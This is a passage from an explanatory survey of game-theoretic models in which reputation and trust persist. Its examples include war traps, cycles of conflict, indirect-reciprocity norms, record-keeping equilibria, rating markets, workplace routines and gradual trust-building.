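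With a fixed cost, employers and workers could still jump from one pattern to another if their expectations changed. Levin shows that random changes in the cost prevent this. The cost is sometimes so high that nobody would make an effort, and sometimes so low that every productive worker would, whatever the others did.

A worker whose cost is just above the lower extreme knows that costs may soon fall below it and that others will then make an effort. This makes a good record more valuable, so the worker already makes an effort. The cost below which effort is certain therefore rises a little, and the same reasoning applies to the new point. A matching argument works down from the upper extreme. Levin shows that the two meet, leaving a single equilibrium. The proof assumes that workers try at least as hard when costs are lower or the group's reputation is better, and that pay does not fall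 below a minimum.

In this equilibrium, the highest cost at which workers make an effort rises with the group's reputation. Two groups that face the same costs can therefore behave differently, because a group with a good reputation keeps it through hard times in which a group with a bad reputation would shirk. A moderate improvement in conditions may do nothing for the group with the bad reputation. Levin draws the same conclusion about groups that face discrimination from employers. If employers base their expectations on an older, less skilled generation, a small training subsidy may not persuade newcomers to invest in skills, but a much larger subsidy would.

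Changing conditions thus remove the multiple equilibria, but the past still matters. As the changes in cost become very small, the starting cost and reputation determine which steady state a group approaches. If costs keep changing, however, they will eventually reach an extreme at which both groups behave alike. A bad start is therefore not permanent, but it can last very long if costs change slowly.

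### War as a signal

In Tirole's corrupt society, buyers are right to be suspicious, because most suppliers cheat. Distrust can also become permanent when it is mistaken. In *War Signals*, Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013) study two ethnic groups, A and B, that can trade with each other. Trade works well only if both sides cooperate, and people in B cooperate only if they think enough people in A will too.

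Group A is either civic, meaning that many of its members are inclined to cooperate, or uncivic, and group B does not know which. In each period, A first decides whether to attack, and a war destroys that period's trade. Each generation learns the history of war and peace from its parents and revises its belief about A by Bayes' rule.

Sometimes war is so attractive to A that either type would attack, and sometimes it is so unattractive that neither would. Rohner and colleagues call these war shocks and peace shocks, and B cannot observe them. In ordinary times, an uncivic A attacks because it has little to gain from trade. A civic A keeps the peace if B trusts it enough to make trade worthwhile, and attacks otherwise.

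Suppose that war shocks and peace shocks each occur in 20 per cent of periods, and that a civic A keeps the peace in ordinary times only if B thinks A is at least 33 per cent likely to be civic. When B's belief is that high, an uncivic A goes to war in 80 per cent of periods and a civic A in 20 per cent. Each war therefore divides B's odds that A is civic by four, and each period of peace multiplies them by four.

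If B starts out 80 per cent confident that A is civic, one war lowers its confidence to 50 per cent and a second lowers it to 20 per cent. Trade is then so poor that even a civic A attacks in ordinary times. Both types go to war in 80 per cent of periods, so B learns nothing about A's type from war or peace. B correctly attributes any peace to a peace shock, so its confidence stays at 20 per cent for ever. Rohner and colleagues call this a war trap.

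A civic A can fall into the trap purely by bad luck. When the two kinds of shock are equally likely, with probability s each, the chance that this ever happens is

(s/(1 − s))^n,

where n is the number by which wars must exceed periods of peace to bring B's confidence below the critical level. In the example, n is 2 and the chance is 6.25 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent after one war and falls to 1.6 per cent after one period of peace. If A avoids the trap, B becomes almost certain that it is civic, and wars continue at the low rate of 20 per cent. (An uncivic A always ends up in the trap.) Two equally civic groups can therefore face very different futures because of one or two accidental wars.

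Expectations also matter when B's confidence is between 33 and 67 per cent in the example, because there is a second, pessimistic equilibrium in which a civic A attacks in ordinary times. In that equilibrium, peace is no evidence of good intentions and does not improve trade, so A has no reason to keep the peace. Rohner and colleagues assume that people play the more informative equilibrium, which makes the trap as small as possible. Under the pessimistic one, a single war would be enough to stop learning.

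Learning stops completely only if both types are equally likely to attack once trust is low. If uncivic groups also have more war shocks than civic ones, each period of peace still raises trust slightly. Low trust is then not a trap in the strict sense, although wars remain frequent when trust is low, and each one reduces it further.

Peacekeeping that only stops the fighting does not rebuild B's trust in A, because B attributes the peace to the foreign troops and learns nothing about A. Rohner and colleagues expect peacekeeping to have a lasting effect only if it also revives trade. Policies that make trade more profitable work more directly, because a civic A then has more to lose from war and keeps the peace even when trust is lower.

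### Conflicts that end because old signals lose their meaning

In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) reach a different conclusion from similar assumptions. Two groups take turns to act, with a new decision maker each time. Members of a normal group want to be peaceful towards a peaceful opponent and aggressive towards an aggressive one. With a small probability μ₀, the other group is bad and always aggressive. A group mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one with probability π.

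The crucial assumption is that each decision maker sees only the other side's latest act, and sees it imperfectly. Somebody who sees aggression does not know whether the other group is bad or whether there was a misunderstanding at some point in the past, after which both sides kept retaliating. The probability that the other group is bad, given that the decision maker in period t sees aggression, is

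μₜ = μ₀/(μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)^t)).

The term 1 − (1 − π)^t is the chance that at least one misunderstanding has occurred by period t. It grows with time, so μₜ falls towards μ₀. A decision maker retaliates if μₜ is above a cutoff that depends on the payoffs.

Suppose that μ₀ is 10 per cent and π is 1 per cent. Mutual peace is worth 1, mutual aggression 0, and being peaceful towards an aggressor −1, so a decision maker acts peacefully only if the probability that the other group is bad is below 49.5 per cent. Someone who sees aggression in period 1 puts that probability at 92 per cent and retaliates. In period 6 the probability is 66 per cent, which is still above the cutoff. In period 12 it falls to 49.4 per cent, and the decision maker acts peacefully despite seeing aggression.

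If the other group is normal, it responds peacefully and the conflict ends. Whoever sees aggression in period 13 knows that any earlier spiral would have ended by then, so aggression is informative again and the cycle starts over. Every conflict between normal groups therefore ends within 12 periods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this is the only equilibrium.

Decision makers who do not know how much time has passed cannot make peace in a particular period, but they still make peace at random times. In the example, somebody who sees aggression tries peace with a probability of about 8 per cent, and a conflict lasts about 13 periods on average.

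Conflict persists even when misunderstandings are rare. When they are rarer, aggression is stronger evidence that a group is bad, so it takes longer for anybody to risk a peaceful act. Conflicts become less frequent but last longer. In the example, two normal groups spend about 6 per cent of the time in conflict even as the probability of a misunderstanding approaches zero. Conflict disappears only if the prior suspicion μ₀ also approaches zero.

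Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars, including La Violencia, which began in 1948, before agreeing to share power in 1957. They acknowledge that showing their mechanism explains such cases would take serious empirical work. In *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, they apply the same idea to breakdowns in trade and communication and to political polarisation.

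### What people believe when they stop learning

In both theories of conflict, hostile acts eventually stop being informative, but the outcomes differ because of what people believe at that point. In *War Signals*, each generation inherits its parents' belief in full, so if learning stops when confidence is at 20 per cent, confidence stays there. In *Cycles of Conflict*, each decision maker starts from the original belief that the other group is probably normal and updates it using only the latest signal. Once that signal is uninformative, the decision maker has no reason to distrust the other group.

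Acemoglu and Wolitzky identify limited memory as the key difference because it prevents information from accumulating. Peaceful acts keep recurring however many recent signals decision makers see, as long as the number is fixed, and even if they also remember a fixed number of old grievances. With complete memory, a group could work out that its own misunderstood act had started the conflict and would immediately try to put things right. Limited memory therefore explains both how a spiral of conflict can last and why it ends.

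A favourable starting belief is just as important. If people initially thought the other group was probably bad, losing all information would return them to distrust.

A trap can end even with perfect memory if groups' types change. Rohner and colleagues consider a version in which groups can switch between civic and uncivic. While B learns nothing, its belief drifts towards the long-run share of time that groups like A are civic. The trap is permanent if that share is below the critical level, but if it is higher, trust eventually returns, and the society alternates between long periods of war and of peace. In the earlier example, if each type turned into the other with a probability of 1 per cent per period, confidence would take about 30 periods to climb from 20 per cent back to 33 per cent. The trap disappears altogether if groups are civic often enough and wars are weak enough evidence.

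Forgetting can also sustain distrust. In another version of *War Signals*, some traders in B learn A's true type during peaceful periods and tell their children, but some families lose the knowledge. If families pass it on reliably, enough people eventually know that A is civic and the trap vanishes, but if they lose it often enough, the trap survives. For example, if a peaceful period informs 10 per cent of the families who do not yet know, and 10 per cent of families fail to pass the knowledge on, at most 47 per cent of B can ever be informed. If 30 per cent fail, the limit is 19 per cent. Wars reduce the informed share further, because nobody trades during a war and so nobody learns anything to replace what families forget.

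## Large populations that rely on records or standing

People in large populations often deal with strangers they will never meet again. They may still behave well if their behavior becomes known, because the next stranger can treat them according to how they treated the last one. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. The state is now the distribution of reputations across the population. Each person has their own reputation, unlike the newcomers in Tirole's model, who inherit one from their group.

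Many of these models come from evolutionary biology, and the people in them do not plan ahead. A strategy that earns more than the others spreads, because its users have more offspring or because other people copy them. The mix of strategies therefore also carries over from one period to the next, and the initial mix can determine the long-run mix.

### How many cooperators it takes

Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) contains a very simple version. When two people meet, each can help the other, which costs the helper c and gives the other b. Defectors never help. Conditional cooperators help unless they know that the other person is a defector, and they know this with probability q. The row player earns:

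| | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Defector** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. On average, one of them earns x(b − c) − (1 − x)c(1 − q), and a defector earns xb(1 − q). The difference is xq(b − c) − c(1 − q), so conditional cooperators spread only if

x > c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)).

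Conditional cooperators take over the population if their initial share is above a threshold and die out if it is below. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 50 per cent when q is 0.5 and 12.5 per cent when q is 0.8. If q is less than c/b, here one third, conditional cooperators die out from any mixed starting population.

Universal defection is stable at both values of q, because a few cooperators among defectors give up payoff to help strangers they don't recognise and get nothing back. Better information enlarges cooperation's basin of attraction but does not start cooperation where there is none.

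The same threshold applies to pairs who may meet again. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, found that indirect reciprocity has the same payoff matrix as direct reciprocity, where the probability that the same two people meet for another round takes the place of q.

The matrix does not show how reputations form. It is based on the assumption that people can refuse to help a known defector without harming their own reputation, although an onlooker might see only the refusal.

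### Rules for good and bad standing

In the donation game, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, and onlookers then label the donor good or bad. The simplest rule, image scoring, labels donors good if they help and bad if they refuse. It gives donors no reason to treat good and bad recipients differently. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that the recipient's label does not affect the donor's future, so a donor who helps some recipients and refuses others must be exactly indifferent between helping and refusing.

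Standing rules also take the recipient's reputation into account. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that uses two labels and depends on the donor's action, the donor's current label and the recipient's label. Only eight of them allow stable cooperation at a high level, and researchers call these the leading eight. They have three principles in common:

- Anyone who helps a good person becomes or stays good.
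- Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes or stays bad.
- A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good.

The rules differ in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses to help a bad one. Each case has two possible verdicts, so there are eight rules.

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a strict rule that is one of the "leading eight" norms. Under this rule, people earn a good label by helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad label by refusing to help a good person or helping a bad one. Simple Standing is more lenient and gives a bad label only to those who refuse to help a good person.

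These rules resist defectors because people can punish a defector without hurting themselves. Someone who refuses to help a good person saves c but gets a bad label, and the next donor withholds help worth b without losing standing. People who always help don't gain either, because they lose c by helping bad recipients. Someone with an undeserved bad label can regain a good one by helping a good person.

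Labelling errors weaken the incentive to help. If onlookers give the wrong label 10 per cent of the time, helping a good person raises the chance of a good label from 10 to 90 per cent, so the benefit b must be at least 1.25 times the cost c. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives general conditions of this form, in which the benefit times the gain in reputation must exceed the cost of helping.

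### One level in pairs, sometimes two in groups

Even when everybody follows the same rule, the share of people with good labels can change. If everybody also shares the same opinion of each person, the share usually has only one long-run level. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) explains why for two-person games. The share changes at a rate that is a quadratic function of the share itself. When labelling errors occur, this rate is positive if nobody is good and negative if everybody is, so it is zero at exactly one share in between.

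Under Stern Judging, suppose 2 per cent of labels are wrong and 2 per cent of attempts to help fail. In the long run, about 96 per cent of people have good labels. If everybody starts with a bad label, they all refuse to help each other. The rule counts refusing to help someone with a bad label as good conduct, so 98 per cent have good labels after one round.

*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) also finds a single stable level for the standard rules when opinions are public. A rule called Staying, which leaves a donor's label unchanged when the recipient is labeled bad, also has a resting point at which everyone is labeled bad. Nobody can earn a good label there, because there is no good person to help. This resting point is fragile, since even a few good people would let good labels spread.

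Larger groups can have two stable levels of cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three in which each member can contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor R, and all three share it equally. A rule and its matching strategy count as a stable pair if no other strategy can invade. At R = 2, 656 stable pairs sustain cooperation. At R = 1.1, where contributing is much less attractive, only 128 do. In all 128, people contribute when both of the others are good, and a good person does not contribute when exactly one of the others is bad.

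Twelve of the 128 rules have two long-run levels. Under these rules, a person in bad standing finds it hard to recover when few people are in good standing. Under the strictest, they can recover only by contributing in a group with two people in good standing. If 5 per cent of the population is in good standing, one group in 400 offers that chance.

In their equation for reputations, the gap between long-run outcomes can be wide. Under one strict rule, good people keep their label when they refuse to contribute to a group with any bad member. Suppose onlookers misjudge good conduct 5 per cent of the time and bad conduct once in 10,000 cases, as in Wei and colleagues' example, and 2 per cent of intended contributions fail. The share of good people settles at 92 per cent if it starts above 5.5 per cent, and at 0.2 per cent if it starts below.

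If more than about 54 per cent of contributions failed for long enough, the high level would disappear and the population would fall to the low one, where it would stay even after the failure rate returned to 2 per cent. If onlookers wrongly approved of bad conduct once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 10,000, only the high level would remain, which would prevent this trap. Wei and colleagues find more generally that the trap appears only when wrong bad labels are much more common than wrong good ones.

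### When observers disagree

So far, everyone has shared the same opinion of each person. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions, and these can differ. Stern Judging works badly in this case because an observer approves of a donor only if the donor treated the recipient as the observer would have. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor, then about how others should treat the donor, and so on.

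The effect is easy to calculate if everyone observes every action and judges each person once per round. Let A be the probability that two observers agree about a randomly chosen person, and e the probability that an observer makes a mistake. Each round multiplies 2A − 1 by (1 − 2e)², which is about 0.92 when e is 2 per cent.

If everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone else, about 73 per cent of opinions are favourable after ten rounds and 51 per cent after fifty. In the long run half are favourable, so help goes to people more or less at random. A good start only delays this, so it is a case of persistence. Without mistakes, the initial level of agreement would last forever.

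Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, find that Simple Standing can keep cooperation stable under private assessment but Stern Judging cannot. Under Simple Standing, someone who wrongly thinks Ann is bad refuses to help her, and nearly everyone else condemns the refusal. Because these observers agree with each other about the refusal, their disagreement with the first person doesn't lead to further disagreements. With errors at 2 per cent, about 96 per cent of opinions stay favourable. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that strict rules fail when observers disagree, although each of the leading eight is stable when opinions are public.

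People can also bring their opinions closer together by talking to each other. In the model in *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024), this averaging keeps cooperation stable against errors under the four of the leading eight norms that approve when a good person helps a bad one. This fits the calculation above, since a donor who helps somebody others dislike may have a different opinion of that person. However, with averaging, slightly different rules can drift into the population because they are at no disadvantage.

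Finer scores are another remedy. Schmid and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that cooperation can be stable when observers rate people on more than two grades. One mistaken judgement then need not turn a good reputation into a bad one.

### Players who look ahead

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021), players consider future payoffs when choosing actions, instead of copying others. They meet at random in a very large population and see only each other's records. Each player survives to the next period with a fixed probability, and newcomers with clean records replace those who leave. An equilibrium consists of a strategy and a steady state, which is a distribution of records that stays the same each period when everyone uses that strategy.

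They focus on equilibria that are strict and coordination-proof. In a strict equilibrium, every player does worse by taking any action other than the prescribed one. In a coordination-proof equilibrium, two partners never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both and neither would want to deviate from it.

How much cooperation is possible depends on what the records contain. First-order records show only a player's own past actions, as on eBay. Second-order records also show what that player's partners did, so others can tell whether a defection was justified. In the underlying prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l.

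With first-order records, a defection harms a player's record by the same amount whoever the partner was. A player gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector. For players to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, the loss from a worse record must therefore be greater than g and less than l. If g is at least as large as l, this is impossible, and permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium.

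The example with b = 3 and c = 1 has g = l = 0.5, so forward-looking players with first-order records cannot cooperate. The table gives the largest share of cooperators for long-lived players whose records contain few errors. The simple strategy in the third column is to cooperate when both partners have fewer than K recorded defections.

| g | l | First-order records, simple strategy | First-order records, best strategy | Second-order records |
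|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | None | All |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | None | All | All |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 71% | All | All |
| 1.5 | 3 | None | None | All |
| 1.5 | 4 | None | All | All |

Under the simple strategy, the share of cooperators cannot exceed l/(1 + l). If nearly everyone had a good record, a good record would be so valuable that players one defection away from losing theirs would cooperate even with defectors, and the punishment of defectors would break down.

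The best strategies use this when g is 1 or more. Players close to losing their good record, whom Clark and colleagues call supercooperators, cooperate with everybody, including defectors. Their records deteriorate more slowly, so fewer players end up as permanent defectors. This works only if l is greater than g + g², which is why the last two rows of the table differ.

A strategy can also have several steady states. In an example from a 2019 paper by Clark and colleagues, players lose their good record after two recorded defections, have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each period, and have 2 per cent of their cooperative acts recorded as defections. The share of players with good records can then stay at 98.6, 91.8 or 64.7 per cent. Players cooperate in 97 per cent of meetings in the best steady state and 42 per cent in the worst.

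Bad records create more bad records. Players with good records defect when they meet someone with a bad one, and their own records then show the defection but not the reason for it. Meanwhile, newcomers keep bringing in clean records.

All three steady states are strict equilibria if, for example, g is 0.4 and l is 4. Strictness concerns each player's incentives and doesn't guarantee that a population will return to a steady state after a disturbance. Clark and colleagues prove that, under the simple strategy, a population converges to the best steady state if its records start out better than in that state, and to the worst steady state if they start out worse than in that one.

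The middle state is a threshold. Near it, a small disturbance grows by about 2.6 per cent per period. Suppose a false rumour ruins the records of a random 5 per cent of the players in the best steady state. The damage fades as newcomers arrive. If the rumour ruins 10 per cent of the records, the population slides to the worst steady state and stays there, provided that everyone keeps to the same strategy on the way down. (The conditions for equilibrium cover only incentives in the steady states.)

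These count as three equilibria under their definition, which pairs a strategy with a steady state, but people play the same way in all three. The 2021 paper proves that a steady state always exists with first-order or second-order records but need not be unique. It attributes the multiplicity to different starting conditions in the infinitely distant past.

Clark and colleagues also simulate an invasion. In a population that tolerates up to four recorded defections, 5 per cent of the players switch to a strategy that tolerates none. These players earn more at first by defecting against cooperators, but their records soon deteriorate and the strategy dies out.

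Less cooperation can be sustained when players can erase their records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), a player who could count on nearly universal cooperation would defect in every period and erase the evidence, so the share of cooperation has an upper limit below 100 per cent. According to the paper, very little is known about the full set of steady-state equilibria, even when records are public and nobody can erase them.

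### Buyers who trust and sellers who deliver

*Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) models an online market in which buyers judge sellers but nobody needs to judge the buyers. If a buyer pays and the seller ships the goods, both earn r, where 0 < r < 1. If the seller keeps the money and ships nothing, the seller earns 1 and the buyer loses 1. Without a purchase, both get 0.

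Each seller either always ships or always cheats. Each buyer buys from everyone, only from sellers with good ratings, only from sellers with bad ratings, or from no one. Some buyers rate sellers honestly, and the rest give everybody a good rating. Successful strategies spread separately among buyers and among sellers.

Image scoring failed in the donation game, but it works in this market because a buyer who avoids a badly rated seller has no reputation to lose. The market always has an equilibrium in which nobody buys and all sellers cheat. It can also have a cooperative equilibrium in which some buyers check ratings and others buy from everyone. The table gives results for a market in which 2 per cent of ratings are wrong and buyers act against their intentions 10 per cent of the time.

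| Gain from an honest sale, r | Share of buyers who must rate honestly | Share who buy without checking, if all rate honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 77% |

If all buyers rate honestly, 98 per cent of sellers ship the goods in the cooperative equilibrium, whatever the value of r. When r is high, cheating earns a seller little more than an honest sale, so losing a few customers is enough to deter it and most buyers don't need to check ratings.

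Masuda and Nakamura simulated the market from many starting mixes of strategies, and every run ended in one of the two equilibria. The set of starting mixes that lead to the cooperative equilibrium grows with r and with the share of buyers who rate honestly.

With r at 0.5 and honest ratings, sellers earn more by shipping than by cheating if badly rated sellers make fewer than 48 per cent as many sales as well-rated ones. In a market where most people refuse to buy, this happens once about 13 per cent of buyers check ratings. Checking ratings is better for a buyer than never buying once about 4 per cent of sellers are honest. About two thirds of well-rated sellers then ship the goods, which is just enough for a buyer who gains 0.5 from an honest seller and loses 1 to a cheat to break even. A new market fails if the share of honest sellers falls below about 4 per cent before enough buyers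 have started to check ratings.

An individual seller's first rating has no lasting effect in this model, because even badly rated sellers make some sales and new ratings replace old ones. Only the mix of strategies in the market is path-dependent. In Levine's model, by contrast, a bad report could trap a single seller.

Masuda and Nakamura keep the share of honest raters fixed and assume that rating takes no effort. If rating does take effort, buyers have a reason to leave it to others. With r at 0.2, the cooperative equilibrium disappears once fewer than 60 per cent of buyers rate honestly, even if nearly every seller has been reliable until then.

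## Partners who learn how to cooperate

Two partners who deal only with each other rely on their shared history, not on strangers' reports as buyers in a rating market do. Parts of that history are hard to undo. The partners may have learned one way of working together and not another, or one may have made the other a promise. Early luck can therefore permanently determine how well they work together, even if they started with the same prospects as a more successful pair.

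### Routines that stop improving

A new plant manager wants the maintenance team to keep the machines running but doesn't know which of its procedures repair them and which only look like work. *Building Routines* (Chassang 2010) studies partnerships of this kind. The proofs used here come from the 2008 working paper of the same title.

In each period, the manager decides whether to continue with the team. Continuing costs the manager k and gives the team π. If the manager continues, each procedure is possible in that period with probability p. A useful procedure costs the team c and works with probability q, while infinitely many useless procedures cost nothing and achieve nothing. The manager sees which procedures were possible, which one the team chose and whether it worked, but only the team knows which ones are useful.

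When an untested procedure fails, the manager can't tell bad luck from shirking. If failure had no consequences, the team would always pick a useless procedure and save c. The manager must therefore sometimes respond to failure by walking away, which hurts both sides, and Chassang proves that cooperation cannot start without this waste. Once a procedure has worked, the manager knows it is useful and only needs to check that the team uses it when it should. In an efficient equilibrium, the manager does not punish its later failures, so bad luck can end a partnership only before it has settled into a routine.

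Suppose both sides know that there are two useful procedures, worth 3 and 2.8 to the manager when they work. Let k = 1, π = 2 and c = 2.3, and let p, q and the discount factor all equal 0.8. These values are close to one of Chassang's illustrations. In the simplest strategies in the working paper, the team tries the best procedure possible that day, and a failure at this stage ends the partnership. Then 64 per cent of pairs discover the better procedure, 13 per cent the worse one, and 23 per cent break up.

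A pair that has found the worse procedure could look for the better one, but even an honest attempt has a 36 per cent chance of producing nothing, because the better procedure may not be possible that day or may fail. To keep the pair honest, the manager must end the partnership with a probability of at least 44 per cent when an attempt produces nothing. Each attempt therefore carries about a 16 per cent risk of losing everything, for an improvement from 2.8 to 3. In this example, further search can be worthwhile only if the first procedure is worth less than about 2.64.

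The unlucky 13 per cent of pairs therefore keep the worse procedure forever, although both sides know that a better one exists. If the manager gets just enough to continue, the team earns 0.97 per period in these pairs and 1.04 in the luckier ones.

Chassang proves that if the two procedures are close enough in value, some pairs settle permanently on the worse one in every efficient equilibrium. Pairs playing the same equilibrium can end up with different routines, so the difference does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen. If the procedures are far apart in value, efficient pairs keep searching until they find the better one or break up. In this version with two procedures, the cost of further search therefore limits the lasting gap in value between surviving pairs.

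The model also rules out two obvious remedies, describing a procedure before the team has used it and fining the team after a failure. Chassang expects, but does not prove, that some waste would remain even with fines, because the manager doesn't know how much a payment hurts the team.

### Promises of future control

A company that cannot pay bonuses may reward an employee by promising more say over future decisions. In *Power dynamics in organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) find that, in the long run, such promises permanently settle who makes the decisions.

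In their model, the employee's favourite project is always possible. It gives the employee B and the company b, where B is larger than b. The company's favourite project is possible with probability p and gives the company B and the employee b. A default project gives both of them nothing. Only the employee knows whether the company's favourite is possible. With B = 2, b = 1 and p = 0.4, the company can choose among four arrangements:

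| Arrangement | Project chosen | Company's average | Employee's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No say | Always the default | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted say | Company's favourite if possible, otherwise the default | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cooperation | Company's favourite if possible, otherwise the employee's | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Full control | Always the employee's favourite | 1 | 2 |

Cooperation is best for the company, but the employee could earn 2 instead of 1 by pretending that the company's favourite isn't possible. The company therefore has to reward the employee for proposing it. The state is the average future payoff per period that the company has promised the employee.

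Suppose this promise is 1.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the employee proposes the company's favourite, the promise rises to 1.56. Otherwise, it falls to 1.44. Today's payoff and the new promise together are worth 1.5 in both cases, so the employee has no reason to lie.

Each time the employee proposes the company's favourite, the part of the promise above 1 grows by 11 per cent. Six such periods in a row raise the promise from 1.5 to above 1.9, and the company can give the employee 2 per period only by handing over full control. A lottery then decides between full control for ever and another round of cooperation at 1.9. Seven periods in a row without the company's favourite lower the promise below 1, where a lottery decides between a restricted say for ever and another round at 1.

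Li and colleagues prove that cooperation ends after a random but finite number of periods. Full control and restricted say both occur with positive probability, and no say is also possible for some parameter values. Two identical companies can therefore end up earning 1 and 0.8 per period forever, even if their employees behaved equally well, because the difference depends only on which projects happened to be possible and how the lotteries turned out. Again, this happens within one equilibrium, the one that is best for the company at the start.

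The company cannot simply take back control, because every project needs effort from both sides. An employee who loses promised control can stop contributing, which would leave the company with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

In an extension, a new project appears that everybody can see and that is better for the company than any of the old ones. If such a project was unlikely to appear and the players are impatient enough, the company may have already promised so much control that it never reaches the point of adopting the project in every period, even though it would prefer to.

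Michael Powell, one of the three economists, applies the idea to the Sears mail-order catalogue in Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017). The catalogue division gained power when it brought in much of the company's revenue, and Sears was still publishing the catalogue in the early 1990s, when it was losing a lot of money. The case fits the model, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as reluctance to close a famous business.

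### Workers who go unrecognised

Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, describe a temporary decline that resembles a trap. Only an attentive manager can recognise good work. Attention lapses at random, and the manager can restore it at a cost. The worker sees neither the lapse nor the restoration, so the manager's reputation is x, the probability the worker assigns to the manager being attentive.

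The worker's effort is proportional to trust, x, because only an attentive manager can reward it. The chance of recognition is proportional to effort, and recognition also requires an attentive manager, so the worker sees that chance as proportional to x². If trust halves, effort halves and the chance of recognition falls by three quarters.

Recognition proves that the manager is attentive and returns x to 1. Without it, trust and effort decline. At first the manager does nothing about lapses, because the worker still trusts the manager and recognition would add little. Later the manager starts to restore attention with some probability, but never often enough to stop the decline.

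The manager's incentives explain this. If the manager always repaired lapses, the worker would stay confident even without recognition, so the manager could save the cost. In equilibrium, then, the manager must be indifferent between paying and not paying. The benefit of paying is the chance of recognition times the gain from it. As effort falls, recognition becomes less likely, so the gain must rise to keep the manager indifferent. It rises only if the relationship keeps getting worse without recognition. Eventually the manager also invests less.

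A single recognition still restores full trust at any point. If the manager discounts the future at all, Halac and Prat's equations imply that trust never falls below some positive level, so recognition eventually comes. The decline is therefore persistent, but it becomes a trap only in the limiting case where the manager is almost infinitely patient and attention costs almost as much as the manager would ever pay.

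If the manager's discount rate is no higher than the rate at which attention lapses, there is only one equilibrium in which trust moves smoothly between recognitions and the manager sometimes invests. There are also equilibria in which trust jumps at certain moments. If attention is expensive, there may be another in which the manager never invests, so the first lapse is permanent. That permanent failure would then result from which equilibrium is played.

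Trust no longer declines steadily if the manager mainly recognises poor work. When effort falls, there is more poor work to catch, so attention becomes more useful as trust weakens. Trust declines for a while and then stays constant until the next recognition.

This is consistent with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's result that bad news divides firms into good and bad reputations. In their model, a breakdown is bad news about the firm whose reputation is at stake, and destroys that reputation. In Halac and Prat's model, catching poor work is bad news about the worker but good news about the manager, since only an attentive manager could have noticed. Either kind of recognition therefore restores the manager's reputation.

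In Halac and Prat's model, the outcome depends on whether lower trust makes news rarer. They suggest the same applies to a firm that sells at a fixed price. If its reputation falls, it sells less, so customers have fewer chances to discover that its products have improved. Levine's sellers face a similar problem, but those with a bad report give up completely, while Halac and Prat's manager still invests occasionally.

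### Starting small and renegotiating

Partners can often choose how much to risk, which affects how much a lack of initial trust can hold them back. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), neither partner knows whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes together, and each decides in every period whether to cooperate or betray.

An example shows why small stakes help. Honest partners each earn the stakes in every period in which both cooperate, and an honest partner loses five times the stakes if betrayed. A dishonest partner gains only by betraying, which earns the stakes once and ends the relationship. With a discount factor of 0.9 and stakes of 1 from the beginning, an honest person joins only if the other is at least 33 per cent likely to be honest.

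If the stakes start at 0.01 and grow by 11 per cent per period, they reach 1 after about 45 periods. A dishonest partner who waits one period gains 11 per cent more but discounts it by 10 per cent, so betraying at once is slightly better. Honest people therefore find out whether their partner is honest at a loss of only 0.05, and they are willing to join if the partner is at least about 9 per cent likely to be honest. Even smaller starting stakes lower this threshold further. Two honest partners can then reach full cooperation from very low trust, and a poor start delays them but has no permanent effect.

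But the partners may renegotiate this plan. If the first period passes without a betrayal, each partner knows that the other is honest, and they have no reason to keep the stakes small. If they raise the stakes to 1 immediately, a dishonest partner who foresees this will wait, because betraying in the second period is then worth 90 times as much as betraying in the first. When renegotiation is possible, the stakes can stay small only while some doubt remains. Watson shows that a strong renegotiation condition selects a unique equilibrium, in which the partners start small, so a gradual start need not be an arbitrary choice among many equilibria.

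Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, study settings where people can cheat a partner, leave, and start again with a stranger. A slow start with each new partner deters cheating, but every new pair would like to skip it. When each partner is unsure how patient the other is, however, both prefer to start slowly.

Renegotiation also affects the models of routines and power. Chassang's manager has to walk away after some failures, although both sides would rather continue. If they always agreed to continue, the team would never have a reason to try a costly procedure, and cooperation could not begin.

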